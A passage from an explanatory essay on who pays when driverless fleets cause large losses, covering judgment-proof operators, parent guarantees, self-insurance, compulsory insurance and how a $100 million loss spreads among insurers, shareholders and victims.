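A company's promise or a court judgment against it is worth only as much as the company can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell analysed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can lose only what it owns will ignore the part of a possible loss above that amount. It will therefore spend too little on preventing harm and operate on too large a scale. It will also have less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses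 that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

In the $100 million example, the operator owed $35 million beyond its insurance. If it has $20 million left, $15 million goes unpaid. Suppose $3 million of extra testing would have removed a 10% chance of this loss. The operator would have saved 10% of the $5 million in its captive and of the $20 million it has left, or $2.5 million on average, so it would not have paid for the testing. Yet the testing would have saved victims, insurers and the operator together $10 million on average.

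Many driverless fleets belong to large groups, but a parent company is normally not liable for its subsidiary's debts. If the parent had guaranteed them, the decision would have been different:

| | Subsidiary alone | With its parent's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owed beyond insurance | $35 million | $35 million |
| Subsidiary pays | $20 million | $20 million |
| Parent pays | $0 | $15 million |
| Victims go without | $15 million | $0 |
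| Group's average saving from the testing | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Worth spending $3 million? | No | Yes |

Victims could recover even less than the middle column shows. If a bank has lent the subsidiary $12 million against its cars, the bank usually takes its money first, which leaves $8 million for the victims and $27 million unpaid. A guarantee from the parent helps only the people to whom the parent gave it, so Ben gets nothing from one that protects the bank.

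Insurers could correct the incentive without any guarantee. The testing would save them 10% of their $60 million, or $6 million on average, so they could offer the operator a discount well above the $500,000 needed to make testing worthwhile. This works only if they can tell good testing from bad. Shavell made the same point about compulsory insurance in a later paper. Compulsory insurance encourages safety when insurers can observe how careful a customer is, but otherwise it may weaken the customer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm.

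In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court considered a man who owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. The court would not let an injured pedestrian sue him personally merely because he had divided the business this way. Someone who buys 20 Cybercabs could try to use limited liability in the same way. Victims would then have more reason to sue the software's developer, which has far more assets than a two-car company, but they might need to prove a defect.

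The largest operators are unlikely to be judgment-proof today. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, enough to pay the $100 million loss 160 times, and a company expecting years of profit has a strong reason to pay victims and stay in business. The risk is greater for small developers, for separate companies that own the cars, and for a large firm facing a disaster that affects millions of private vehicles. California's self-insurance test is based on the manufacturer's own net worth and does not require a guarantee from its parent, so a rich group could put its fleet in a subsidiary that barely passes.

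### Should fleets insure themselves?

Self-insurance keeps the cost of a fault with the company that can fix it. If Waymo pays for every crash its software causes, it saves money as soon as it prevents one, rather than when an insurer lowers its premium. Self-insurance also avoids cover that may be scarce or overpriced. The fleet described earlier, with a 2% yearly chance of a bad release, would have paid an insurer $1.49 million a year more than its expected claims. A group with billions in reserve could avoid much of that extra cost. A start-up with the same software would have to pay it, so driverless transport may end up with fewer competitors.

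A serious drawback of self-insurance is the loss of an outside insurer that has its own money at stake and can ask awkward questions before a software release. A company that insures itself may be very good at finding software faults and still underestimate how often they occur. The value of an outside check depends on the insurer, though. One that covers only crashes costing more than $50 million may look at the software once a year and learn little.

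Self-insurance also keeps claims data private. An ordinary insurer can combine the claims of many customers and use them to price cover for the next fleet, while a self-insured company may never tell anyone what it paid. California requires reports on crashes and breakdowns, but these do not show the cost of a claim. The state could require companies to report claim costs as a condition of the self-insurance certificate, and publish totals that do not identify victims. This would cost the companies little and give insurers some of the data on claim size that they have lacked.

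State insurance departments supervise how insurers treat claimants, but they may have less power over a company that pays its own claims. Ben would be negotiating with the company whose car hit him, which also holds the recording of the crash.

Self-insurance seems most defensible for a company whose assets far exceed the damage its cars could plausibly cause, and least defensible for one that barely meets a $5 million test that ignores its fleet. Combining self-insurance with bought cover could keep much of the benefit of each. If the operator kept the first $10 million of every loss and had to buy cover above that, it would still pay for most of its own mistakes, and an outside insurer would have a reason to examine the risk of a large loss.

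### Who bears the cost in the end

The party that writes the cheque often recovers the money from someone else. The $100 million loss could spread like this:

| Who pays at first | Amount | Who may bear it later |
|---|---|---|
| The captive insurer | $5 million | The operator's shareholders |
| Insurers and reinsurers | $60 million | Their shareholders and their other customers |
| The operator | $20 million | Its shareholders and lenders |
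| Nobody | $15 million | Victims, their own insurers and taxpayers |

Insurers will try to recover their share through higher premiums. The main insurer in the example paid $20 million. If it collects $1 billion a year from other commercial motor customers, it could recover the loss by charging them 2% more for a year. A bus company with no driverless cars would then help pay for the robotaxis' software fault. Competition limits this, because an insurer that did not cover the robotaxis can keep its old prices and take those customers.

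Passengers pay only if the operator survives and can raise its fares. If the operator has its parent's guarantee, the group would bear $40 million of the loss. Recovering that over five years, at Waymo's 500,000 rides a week, would add about 31 cents to each fare. But taxi companies with human drivers would not have this cost, and passengers can easily switch apps, so shareholders would probably bear most of it.

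Shareholders are well placed to bear the cost because they chose the investment, can spread their money across many companies and can replace managers who release bad software. But their liability is limited, so once the operator's money is gone, the rest of the loss falls on people who made none of those choices.

If the 50 victims share the unpaid $15 million equally, each is left $300,000 short. But those who settle early can be paid in full, while a child whose injuries take years to assess may find that earlier claims have used up the insurance. Some victims can claim on their own underinsured motorist cover, which Smith explains pays out when the responsible party's limit is too low. That moves part of the loss to other drivers through their premiums. Health insurers and public programmes may pay hospital bills, but they do not usually replace lost wages. A pedestrian whose household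 has no car may have no motor policy to claim on.
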